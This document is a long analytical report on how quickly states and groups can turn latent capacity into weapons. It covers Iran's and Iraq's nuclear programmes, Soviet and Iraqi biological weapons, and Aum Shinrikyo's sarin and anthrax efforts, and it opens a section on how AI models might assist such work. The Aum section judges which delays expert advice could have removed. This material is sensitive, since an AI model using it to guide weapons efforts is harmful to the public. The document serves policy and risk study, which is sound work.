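Iran's intentions and planning are less certain. American intelligence agencies judged for years that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003 and had not decided to build a bomb. A government that wanted to stay at the threshold would behave this way, but so would one whose leaders disagreed about what to do. Israel and some outside experts believe that Iran secretly preserved important parts of the old programme, which, if true, would be fairly strong evidence of a plan. The label "threshold state" fits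 Iran in early 2025 better than it has ever fitted Japan, though the case for it rests partly on guesses about what Iranian leaders wanted.

### Iraq's crash programme

Iraq had spent most of the 1980s secretly trying to make its own highly enriched uranium. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the effort was worth perhaps $5–10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. A 1988 plan called for a first weapon in 1991. But work on the uranium, the device and a means of delivery had advanced unevenly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which draws on IAEA reports. A summary from the Acronym Institute states that the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had itself made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material.

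In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and an American-led coalition began to gather in the Gulf. Iraq responded with a crash programme, revealed in 1995, to build one bomb for use by April 1991 (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Because Iraq's own enrichment plants were not ready, its scientists planned to take highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

This looked like a way round the bottleneck. Iraq already had the fuel, considerable experience with uranium metal, and several versions of a weapon design. But the plan still required the scientists to:

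- extract the uranium from the fuel;
- build a small centrifuge plant and enrich some of the uranium further;
- turn the product into metal;
- finish and build the device;
- choose a test site and find a way to deliver the weapon.

Much of this had barely begun. By 1996 the IAEA had still found no evidence of practical progress towards the centrifuge plant, which would apparently have needed foreign parts. Iraq later said that its design ideas had been only preliminary and that it had had no programme of experiments to test them. It had an obvious motive to play down its progress, but the IAEA also concluded that Iraq had faced "significant hurdles" to completing a first device. A warhead would have taken longer still, because the 1988 design was far too heavy for a missile.

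If the extraction and enrichment had worked, Iraq could have had enough material for one low-yield device by the end of 1991. The Iraqi scientists estimated that they could not have assembled the device before the end of 1992, about twenty months after the target date. They were ready to start extracting the uranium in January 1991, when coalition bombing destroyed the equipment they needed.

Iraqi officials later gave a different reason for the failure, saying they had dropped the plan because they realised that inspectors would notice. British intelligence did not accept this. Its analysts wrote in an August 1995 assessment, quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, that Iraq had lacked enough fissile material for a device. The disagreement with the IAEA's account may be about whether the extra enrichment would have worked. Either way, Iraq was well short of a nuclear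 weapon when the bombing started.

The crash programme might have saved Iraq little time compared with its original programme. According to the IAEA, a device made with home-produced uranium would not have been ready before late 1992, about when the crash programme might have finished. Using reactor fuel would have provided the uranium months earlier, but the scientists would still have had to complete the device. Both dates are rough, and some experts familiar with the inspections thought a determined crash effort could have produced a workable device in 6 to 24 months. Even by their estimate, having the reactor fuel did not put Iraq within a few weeks of a bomb.

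A crash effort must still complete every step that the ordinary programme left unfinished. More money and staff may speed up some of those steps, but engineers cannot test a device they have not designed or enrich uranium in a plant they have not built.

It inherits the old organisation as well. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, describes an Iraqi programme whose rival agencies blamed one another for delays. In 1985 its leading scientists promised Saddam Hussein a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. When they finally had to explain the delay, they blamed an agency run by his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam put Kamil in charge of the whole programme. In the autumn of 1990 Kamil falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having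 nuclear weapons.

Foreign governments underestimated how close Iraq was to a bomb, whereas Saddam had overestimated it. British analysts had missed much of the programme. According to the Iraq Inquiry, they concluded after the Gulf War that Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993 if the war had not happened, two years earlier than they had previously thought.

### After the attacks of 2025 and 2026

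In June 2025 Israeli and American forces attacked Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants. US intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb, and after the attacks they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. A second war began on 28 February 2026, but by early May the estimate had not changed, according to sources cited in The Straits Times. If the estimate is right, Iran is no longer a threshold state by the definition used here.

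The second war added so little partly because American forces concentrated on conventional military targets and partly because few easily destroyed nuclear targets remained. Iran also seems to have kept its uranium. Before the first attack it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA considers enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the Iranian programme, thinks much of the uranium is probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

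Some of the damage is hard to measure in months. Israel has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former inspector, believes this makes it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. The attacks may also have changed what Iran's leaders want. Levite and Dalton suggest the leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb left them open to attack.

The IAEA can no longer check where the uranium is, which is the most important assumption behind these estimates. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). It therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, though it did not claim that Iran had. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but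 have had no access to other nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). That is reassuring about the sites foreigners know to watch, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen.

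Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iranian sites almost every day and would have had a good chance of noticing if Iran moved its uranium or began enriching it to weapons grade. Detecting such moves now depends mainly on foreign intelligence services. The attacks have probably lengthened Iran's conversion time, but if those services were slow to notice a new effort, other governments could have less warning than they had when Iran was closer to a bomb.

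## Biological weapons in the Soviet Union and Iraq

Biological weapons need no ingredient as scarce as the highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb. According to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a history by the UN body that took over weapons inspections in Iraq, microbes reproduce themselves and all the equipment for producing them also has civilian uses. The Soviet Union and Iraq still needed years to develop biological weapons, even though both had trained biologists, money and secrecy.

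### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in 1928. In 1938 Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to use them, but much of its early arsenal seems to date from after 1945. According to Igor Domaradskij, one of the programme's scientists, it was so unproductive by the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it.

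Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, suggests two reasons for the decline. Senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unimportant, and Soviet biology was weak. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, so a generation of biologists never learned the subject properly.

Genetic engineering revived the Soviet programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, promoted the military uses of modern biology to get funding for the field. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. A few months later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons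 Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The programme violated the treaty from the time it came into force in 1975.

Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1973 and funded by the defence ministry. The programme had 40 to 50 research and production sites across Biopreparat, the older military laboratories, and parts of the agriculture and health ministries. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, puts the number of people involved at 65,000.

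By 1990 the Soviet programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, but its stockpiled weapons still contained only conventional strains. The genetically altered strains were ready by about 1990, too late for the military to adopt them before the country collapsed. Despite its many staff and sites, the Soviet Union had spent about 18 years on a new generation of weapons without adding any to its arsenal.

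### The reserve plants

The Soviet military planned to supplement its stockpile with new production in a long war. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight "mobilization capacity production facilities", which would start work on an order given before a major war with the United States. He writes that together they could begin producing thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year of the order. That period would not cover all the steps needed to turn the agents into weapons and field them.

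The best documented of these plants is at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes it as one of six "mothballed" Biopreparat plants intended for mobilisation for total war, which officials called the "special time". It did research and small-scale production in peacetime but never ran at full capacity.

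For such a plant to start quickly, a great deal had to exist already:

- a finished factory, which at Stepnogorsk meant 25 buildings, with heat and electricity from a civilian plant next door;
- a trained workforce, which grew there from 350 people in 1984 to about 800 in 1991;
- agents that the military had already tested as weapons;
- production methods that staff had worked out and written down;
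- munitions to fill and aircraft to carry them.

This preparation took far longer than the planned start-up. Construction at Stepnogorsk began in 1982, and its scientists did not finish developing their main product, a new anthrax agent, until 1988. They also had help from a military institute in Sverdlovsk, whose first scientists had begun work in 1949. Between 1984 and 1987 the authorities moved specialists and equipment from that institute to Stepnogorsk.

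Nobody knows whether the plants would have met their schedule. NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center* cites an estimate by Western experts that Stepnogorsk could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in ten months, but the plant never went into full production. A factory that has never run at capacity may have undiscovered faults, and Soviet managers had good reasons to tell their superiors that everything was ready.

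The Soviet Union's reserve plants are the closest biological counterpart to nuclear latency, but unlike Japan, the Soviet Union already had the weapons. The plants gave it the latent capacity to build a much larger arsenal, so a nuclear-armed state with an idle warhead factory would be a closer comparison than Japan. The Soviet Union was also not hedging, because it was not refraining from making the weapons.

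The plants probably brought few of the political benefits that Fuhrmann describes, because the Soviet government denied having any such capability. Its plans for the weapons remain unclear. In a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, Leitenberg listed the intended enemy, the circumstances of use and the means of delivery among the unresolved questions.

Delivery was probably the weakest part of the Soviet program. Soviet aircraft could have reached Europe, China and Alaska with biological weapons, but not the rest of the continental United States. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile, despite reports that one existed. Delivery would therefore have limited an attack on most of the United States, and starting up the plants faster would not have helped.

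### What outsiders knew

Western governments suspected the Soviet programme for a decade before they understood it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from the military institute in Sverdlovsk and killed about 70 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. By the mid-1980s the American government was openly accusing the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive programme, for example in *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a Defense Intelligence Agency booklet for the public.

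The size of Biopreparat became clear only in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990, and Western experts made their first visits in January 1991. The experts left more suspicious than when they arrived, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010).

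The secrecy worked inside the Soviet Union as well. Biopreparat institutes told the public that they did civilian research, and told many of their own staff that they worked on defence against biological attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 employees, only 30 were cleared for offensive work, though others surely guessed that it was going on. The Politburo member responsible for the arms industry gave even Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme.

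Other governments that only suspect a programme exists have little idea how long it would need to produce weapons. To estimate that for the Soviet Union, they would have had to know about the reserve plants, their staff and the state of their equipment. Without informants such as Pasechnik, they could easily have mistaken the start of wartime production for ordinary activity at a civilian biotechnology plant. They might then have had no warning for most of the year that the plants needed.

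### Iraq's programme, 1985 to 1990

Iraq's biological programme was much smaller than the Soviet one or Iraq's own chemical and missile programmes. UNMOVIC dates the programme's main steps as follows.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1970s | Iraq sets up a first biological programme, then closes the institute running it in 1978, citing poor results |
| 1983 | The head of the chemical weapons programme expresses interest in biological weapons, but nothing practical follows |
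| 1985 | A small biological group starts work at Iraq's main chemical weapons site and orders supplies from abroad |
| Mid-1987 | The group moves to the Technical Research Centre, a branch of the security service, and expands |
| Early 1988 | Field trials begin |
| March to December 1988 | Iraq builds Al Hakam, a dedicated factory in the desert |
| Early 1989 | Production starts at Al Hakam |
| After August 1990 | Iraq takes over two civilian sites, increases production and starts filling weapons |
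| 1991 | Iraq destroys the weapons, by its own later account 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads |

Iraq therefore took about five years to go from a small research group to filled weapons, which is a rough conversion time for a state starting with little more than laboratories. The conversion took only months if counted from the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, when the programme began filling weapons, but by then Iraq had already tested its agents and built a factory.

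The same crisis led Iraq to begin a crash nuclear programme, which produced no bomb. The biological programme could move quickly because it had much less left to do. It had also relied on the chemical weapons programme for its first laboratories, the munitions for its trials and the basic design of its bombs.

UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq's biological bombs, mostly adapted from chemical ones, could not spread agents efficiently, and that Iraq had deployed no weapon specifically designed to do so. Saddam Hussein seems to have had a higher opinion of his arsenal. In November 1990 he told advisers that few countries could match Iraq in chemical and "germ" weapons, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*.

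Whether Iraq had a fielded weapon by the end of 1990 depends on how strictly we apply the requirement that it work. According to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*, Rolf Ekeus, who led the first UN inspection commission, reported that Iraq had deployed filled bombs and missile warheads and prepared them for use. Military units had the weapons and could presumably have launched them. But Iraq never used them, and the inspectors' judgement suggests they would have performed badly.

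The number of weapons is also uncertain. Iraq eventually said it had made 75 "special" missile warheads, 50 chemical and 25 biological, but the inspectors had evidence of at least 100, according to the Arms Control Association. By 2003 they had accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed.

### Why inspectors missed Iraq's factory

Foreign intelligence services did not know what Al Hakam was before the 1991 war, so the coalition never bombed it. In May 1991 Iraq told the UN about the site but described it as a civilian plant. Inspectors who visited that September noticed its bunkers and air defences and saw little economic reason for the plant. Their samples came back negative, and they could not prove their suspicions for almost four years.

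Inspectors misjudged Al Hakam partly because they applied their own safety standards. The plant had so little protection against leaks that they assumed nobody would use it to produce dangerous organisms, but Iraq had accepted more risk to its workers. Levite and Dalton warn that foreign experts can misjudge nuclear programmes in the same way.

The vaccine plant that Iraq took over in 1990 was even harder to identify. A foreign company had built it for a genuine civilian purpose, and converting it required only small changes. The inspectors received no intelligence about it. They visited from 1991 onwards and recognised that it could make biological weapons, but concluded that it had not.

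In July 1995 Iraq admitted to producing biological agents on a large scale, after inspectors pressed it to explain what had happened to its imported supplies. It admitted to filling weapons only after Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the programme, defected the following month. UNMOVIC was somewhat reassured that Iraq could not hide everything from such intrusive inspections. But the record on warning time is bad, because outsiders did not prove that the weapons had existed until about four years after the date Iraq gave for destroying them.

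### Skill, teamwork and management

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks accounts of biological weapons usually put too much weight on materials and published science. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she argues that developing these weapons is slow and expensive and rarely produces the expected results, however much a state spends. She bases this on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Her cases include the Soviet Union, Iraq and much smaller efforts, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's.

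Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably, so scientists need skills that they cannot get from a manual. They acquire this tacit knowledge through practice and by working alongside people who already have it. A weapon also requires several kinds of specialist, and someone has to get them to cooperate, so she treats the organisation of work, management and the social environment as causes of success or failure in their own right. Secrecy makes all of this harder because people learn less from colleagues they are not allowed to talk to.

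The Soviet case supports her view that written knowledge has limits. Soviet scientists had been reading published accounts of the American wartime programme since the late 1940s, yet they needed decades of their own work. When the authorities wanted Stepnogorsk to take over from Sverdlovsk, they moved experienced people there rather than relying on documents alone. Iran seems to have reasoned similarly. In 1997 it tried hard to recruit scientists from two leading Biopreparat institutes, but Leitenberg could identify only about 10 to 12 people from the wider Soviet system who went, none of them from Biopreparat's main institutes.

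Other causes could explain part of the Soviet delay. Lysenko's influence had left the country short of geneticists, so it lacked ordinary textbook knowledge as well as skill. Some military officials doubted that they needed the weapons. The lack of a way to deliver them to the United States may have reflected priorities more than ability, since the Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear missiles.

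The evidence from Iraq is more mixed. Its first programme failed after several years and its second produced inefficient weapons, which is consistent with Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Progress sped up after 1987, when the group left a host organisation that considered its work incompatible with the site and joined one willing to expand the work. That fits her emphasis on management, although the group gained staff and equipment at the same time.

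A fairly small Iraqi team learned to produce agents in quantity within about four years, and it built Al Hakam in ten months despite working in secret. A lack of equipment also held the team back. In 1988 foreign suppliers could not get export licences for machinery that Iraq wanted, so it had to take equipment from other sites. Weaknesses in skill and organisation probably reduced the quality of Iraq's weapons more than they delayed them.

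Her argument also offers an answer to why nobody has carried out a large biological attack if the weapons are so easy to make. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of her book, recalls that listeners at his lectures on the subject almost always asked this, and that he had never found his own answers satisfactory. The need for tacit knowledge may explain much of this, but the absence of attacks is weak evidence for that explanation, because most groups and governments may not want to carry one out.

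### Modern tools and contract services

The main reply to Ouagrham-Gormley is that biology has changed since these programmes ended. Laboratories can now buy custom DNA, standard kits and automated equipment, and can pay contract firms to do work that the Soviet Union had to train its own specialists for. Tacit knowledge becomes less of a bottleneck if buyers can get reliable results without having the skill themselves.

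Iraq's experience partly supports this reply. Iraq hadn't had to design the foreign-built vaccine plant, and converting it took months at most. Purchased equipment and supplies also helped the programme start in 1985. In both cases, Iraq used expertise that other people had already built into a product.

According to George Mason University's (2024) summary, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools, including AI, create new problems that require new kinds of expertise to solve. The Soviet programme is a good historical example, because genetic engineering was the powerful new tool of the 1970s and did not quickly give the Soviet military better weapons. It is a less convincing guide to the present, because Soviet scientists were learning techniques that were new everywhere at the time and that students now learn routinely.

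Contractors also make secrecy harder. Foreign companies had largely built Iraq's main chemical weapons site, and their presence exposed its purpose. Iraq therefore kept all foreign companies and contractors out of Al Hakam. A programme that buys services today takes a similar risk each time a supplier asks what an order is for. It still needs someone who knows what to order, can judge the results and can combine the pieces into a weapon.

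The Soviet and Iraqi programmes both ended before modern services were common, so they cannot show how large the effect of such services would be. Researchers also lack a good measure of the skill involved. Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* describes the transfer of weapons skills between groups as poorly understood. Modern tools have probably made individual laboratory tasks easier. There is much less reason to think they have shortened the whole path to a fielded weapon by a similar amount, because that path also includes testing, delivery and managing a secret organisation.

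## Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to make biological and chemical weapons between 1990 and 1995. Unlike the Soviet Union and Iraq, it had no army or ministries behind its weapons programmes, but it had money, trained scientists, its own buildings and leaders who wanted to kill large numbers of people. Its biological weapons seem to have harmed nobody, but it killed 21 people in two attacks with sarin, a nerve agent.

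Aum began as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world and eventually decided that his followers should hasten it. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, the cult had access to hundreds of millions of dollars in donations.

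*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the weapons. It is the second edition of a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, and draws on 25 interviews with six former members, some of them on death row. The researchers could not record the prison interviews. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to take part, so the account of his failure comes largely from colleagues, who may have had reasons to blame him.

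### The biological programme

In late 1989 Asahara wanted to kill a lawyer who represented the families of cult members, and he asked his followers what the strongest poison was. One named botulinum toxin, which a bacterium produces. The cult killed the lawyer by other means, but a few months later, after Aum's candidates lost badly in a national election, Asahara ordered his followers to obtain the bacterium. The dates below come mainly from Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, who took part in both the chemical and biological programmes.

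| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 1990 | Asahara orders the botulinum work, and Endo takes charge |
| March to July 1990 | The cult makes hundreds of tonnes of liquid and releases it around Tokyo 20 to 40 times, but nobody notices |
| October 1990 | Police arrest three leaders over a land purchase, and the cult removes all traces of its weapons work |
| 1992 | The programme restarts with anthrax |
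| May to August 1993 | The cult releases its anthrax material repeatedly in Tokyo, with no known human casualties |
| November 1993 | A botulinum attack on the head of a rival religious organisation fails |
| November 1994 | An attempt to poison another lawyer fails |
| 15 March 1995 | The last attack, at a Tokyo subway station, harms nobody |

The simplest explanation for five years of failure is that the cult never had a dangerous organism. Bleek thinks it probably did not obtain or isolate the right bacterium for botulinum toxin. The evidence on anthrax is stronger, because genetic tests on material from the 1993 releases identified a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals.

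Two former members said their colleagues had known the strain was not lethal but believed that Endo could make it so by "genetic engineering". Danzig and colleagues suspect that he was trying to follow published research, though they stress that this is a hypothesis. Bleek thinks modifying the strain was almost certainly beyond the cult's abilities. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) lists possible sabotage among the causes of the failure, along with delusion, bumbling and a short attention span. If the members did know that the strain was not lethal, there is less reason to suspect sabotage.

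The cult also had contaminated cultures and homemade equipment that kept breaking down. Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had solved one problem, another would probably have stopped it.

Aum's members had plenty of evidence that their biological weapons did not work. One man fell into a tank of the supposed botulinum culture, nearly drowned and showed no signs of illness. Others accidentally inhaled the anthrax material and stayed healthy. Nakagawa tested the botulinum product on mice and found no toxic effect, but some mice died, and he said Asahara took those deaths as a sign of success. Nakagawa's memory of the test is unreliable. In one 2010 interview he mentioned a single dead mouse, and in another, a few months later, he mentioned more than a hundred.

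Endo blamed the spraying equipment for the anthrax failures. His high rank in the cult, which he owed largely to his religious standing and fundraising, helped keep his programme going.

### The chemical programme

The cult started work on chemical weapons in the summer of 1990, at a new rural site, but dismantled everything after the arrests that October. Hideo Murai, a physicist and one of Asahara's closest deputies, revived the idea in 1993. He asked Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, to study chemical weapons. Tsuchiya said Murai presented the research as a way to recognise an attack on the cult.

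| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 1993 | Murai gives Tsuchiya the task |
| July 1993 | Tsuchiya makes his first sarin, 10 to 20 grams |
| September 1993 | The cult declares a large sarin factory complete |
| November 1993 to May 1994 | Three sarin attacks on individuals fail, and one badly poisons an attacker |
| 27 June 1994 | An attack in the city of Matsumoto kills 8 people and injures 200, but the judges it was aimed at survive |
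| September 1994 to January 1995 | The cult attacks several people with VX, another nerve agent, and kills one |
| December 1994 | The factory closes without having produced any sarin |
| 20 March 1995 | A sarin attack on the Tokyo subway kills 13 people |
| 5 May 1995 | The last attack, with hydrogen cyanide, injures four |

The cult took about a year from June 1993 to carry out a lethal sarin attack, but only about a month to make the first sample. Nakagawa believed that Tsuchiya had begun by the spring, which would add a few months to the laboratory stage. Even so, most of the time went into making larger amounts and working out how to use them. Danzig and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a chemist needs weeks to make a chemical weapon and a biologist months to make a biological one. Tsuchiya's laboratory work roughly fits this rule, but the cult's conversion time was much longer.

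The sarin factory was the largest failure. Murai wanted about 70 tonnes of sarin, but Tsuchiya remembered making only about 30 kilograms in the laboratory. Roughly a hundred members helped build or run the factory, and a later United Nations estimate put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. Nakagawa said the managers tried to copy a laboratory process at industrial scale without knowing how to run such a project. They were also in a hurry. Poor welding caused leaks, and a serious accident in July 1994 released toxic liquid.

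The first edition of the CNAS study said the factory had made a little sarin. The second edition withdrew the claim after more interviews. Nakagawa still thought the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years, but he had never run a chemical plant.

The cult improvised the subway attack. In January 1995 it began destroying its stock of sarin because it expected a police raid. Two days before the attack, its leaders ordered a new batch, which was only about half as pure as the sarin used in Matsumoto. More than 6,000 people were counted as injured, mostly because they sought compensation, but Danzig and colleagues think probably only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm.

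CTC Sentinel concludes from the death toll that even terrorists with scientific knowledge and money did not build a true weapon of mass destruction. Danzig and colleagues are more worried, arguing that the attack would have killed more people if the cult had kept its purer sarin or spread what it had more effectively. The two judgements are compatible. The cult fell far short of its aims, but it used a rushed batch, so the death toll is a poor measure of what it could have done.

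### Why sarin worked better than anthrax

Danzig and colleagues think chemical weapons were easier for Aum than biological ones for several reasons. A chemist with ordinary training could learn much of what was needed by reading, the ingredients were easier to buy under a commercial pretext, and more people knew how to build chemical plants than large biological ones. The cult could also check quickly whether a chemical was potent. With bacteria, it never knew for certain what it had, so when an attack failed, it could not tell whether the organism or the sprayer had caused the failure.

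Growing bacteria also depends more on practice. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of the first edition (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises the importance of this tacit knowledge in state programmes.

But the comparison involves only one leading scientist in each program. Tsuchiya was a capable chemist working in his own field. Endo had trained in virology, left before finishing his doctorate, and then had to work with bacteria. A skilled bacteriologist might have done much better than Endo, and a weaker chemist much worse than Tsuchiya, so we cannot tell from Aum's record how much of the gap was due to the weapons and how much to the people.

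### Which delays advice could have removed

The table gives a rough judgement of how much a knowledgeable adviser who kept the cult's secrets would have helped it. The answers in the middle column are untested inferences from the causes that former members and investigators have described.

| Cause of delay or failure | Would advice have helped? | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria | It could have exposed the problem but not supplied a dangerous strain | Genetic tests for anthrax; inference for botulinum |
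| Little practice with bacteria | Partly | Inference, mainly from Endo's training |
| A factory beyond its designers' experience | Probably a good deal | Interviews |
| Rushed construction and homemade equipment | A little, if the leaders had listened | Interviews |
| Leaders who overruled their scientists | Hardly at all | Interviews |
| Arrests and fear of raids | No | Interviews and public events |

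Advice would probably have helped most with the factory. According to Nakagawa, only one of the people researching large-scale production had worked in a chemical plant, and that was for a year in a different kind of plant. Fumihiro Joyu, another senior member, tried and failed to recruit an experienced Russian chemical engineer. Because the cult had to keep its work secret, it could not advertise for specialists or show its plans to an outside firm. A discreet adviser could have supplied some of the missing expertise but could not have done physical work such as welding.

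Better advice would have helped much less with the first sample of sarin. Tsuchiya found what he needed in a university library and made the sample in about a month, so even perfect advice could have saved only weeks at that stage, or perhaps a few months if Nakagawa's earlier starting date is right.

Cult members recognized the problems with several of the worst decisions and said so. In December 1993 a colleague warned Murai that the vehicle for a sarin attack would catch fire. Murai went ahead, and it caught fire. Tsuchiya said that Murai severely scolded him in April 1994 when he complained that the cult was using the wrong production method. Nakagawa recalled telling Asahara in 1993 that the anthrax strain was bad. All three accounts come from former members, who might exaggerate their own good sense, but they fit the cult's strict hierarchy. Another source of expert advice would have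 changed little unless Asahara or Murai had trusted it more than their own people.

Advice also would not have given the cult a dangerous organism. Nakagawa said he once telephoned the U.S. Centers for Disease Control about obtaining anthrax and hung up when asked who he was and why he wanted it. The cult avoided legitimate microbe collections because it feared that investigators could trace an order.

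*Tacit Knowledge*, a Second Thoughts essay on AI and biological risk, reasonably uses Aum as a case study of what happens without hands-on skill, but skill was only one of several obstacles. Bleek thinks Aum's bungling mattered about as much as the weapons' inherent difficulty. A better-run group could avoid much of that bungling without new technical help.

Good advice might have been most dangerous if it had persuaded the cult to give up on biological weapons. Asahara came to favour chemical weapons only in the summer of 1993, after the anthrax releases had failed. An adviser who recognised the problem earlier could have saved some of the time, money and attention that went into useless bacteria. But this would not have saved all the time since 1990, because arrests in October 1990 ended the first round of both programmes, and the cult's leaders then spent much of their energy on lawsuits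 and disputes with neighbours.

### What the police could have noticed

The first signs of violence appeared before either weapons programme began. In November 1989, the lawyer Asahara wanted dead disappeared with his wife and baby son, and relatives found an Aum badge in their home. Police waited 16 days before visiting the cult.

In the summer of 1993, people living near an Aum building in Tokyo complained about a foul smell, and a jelly-like substance fell around it. Police took samples, but according to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the subway attack, almost two years later. A test would have found only the harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, but even that would have been suspicious, because a religious group had no good reason to spray anthrax from its roof.

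After the Matsumoto attack in June 1994, police concentrated on a victim who had weedkiller at home. In July, neighbours of the cult's sarin factory complained about a smell, and after another leak in November, police collected soil that contained chemical traces of sarin production. A national newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995, eleven weeks before the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues explain that Japan had no law against making poison gas, so police needed evidence of another crime. Fingerprints eventually linked a member to a kidnapping, and police planned a raid for 22 March. The cult learned of the plan and attacked the subway on 20 March.

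The complaints about the anthrax building came at about the time Tsuchiya made his first sarin. If the police had understood what the cult was doing, they could have had most of a year's warning before the Matsumoto attack. They had none, because they could not tell from a smell that anyone was making a weapon. They had at least eleven weeks' warning before the subway attack, but could not act in time.

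Even limited police attention disrupted the cult's weapons work. Although the 1990 arrests were about land, they led the cult to dismantle its weapons facilities. Publicity in January 1995 led it to destroy most of its sarin. The threat of a raid then hastened the subway attack, but also left the cult with a weaker weapon than it had three months earlier.

Even a more alert police force would have found it difficult to recognise a programme like Aum's from outside. Danzig and colleagues point out that someone who saw only the search for uranium would have thought the cult bizarre and basically harmless, while someone who saw only the chemical work would have thought it highly capable. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) describes a "serial propagation of misinformation" by later writers about the biological work. For example, many accounts say that Aum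 went to Zaire in 1992 to collect the Ebola virus, but Danzig and colleagues found no evidence that anyone on the trip tried to do so.

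## AI assistance with biological and chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo could have used expert advice on several of its problems, and a frontier model is now one possible source of such advice. How much closer it would bring a group to a weapon depends on which part of the work it helps with. The path from an idea to a fielded weapon has five broad stages, which can overlap:

- planning, which includes choosing an agent and deciding how to make and use it;
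- acquisition of materials, equipment and, for a biological weapon, a dangerous organism;
- production of enough of the agent;
- testing, to find out whether it works;
- delivery, which requires a way to spread the agent and people able to use it.

Researchers have studied AI's effect on this work in very different ways, and most of their methods cover only some of the stages.

| Kind of evidence | Stages covered | What it measures |
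|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices | Production, and planning the experiments | Success at practical tasks |
| Experts judging AI-assisted plans | All five, but only on paper | Expert opinion of the plans |
| Automated tests of a model | Parts of planning, acquisition and production | Answers and designs on a computer |
| Drug-design software turned towards toxic molecules | Choice of agent | Predicted toxicity |
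| Quantitative risk model | All five, combined | The modeller's estimates |

Only the laboratory trial shows what people manage to do with their hands, so it deserves particular weight.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' experience with the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

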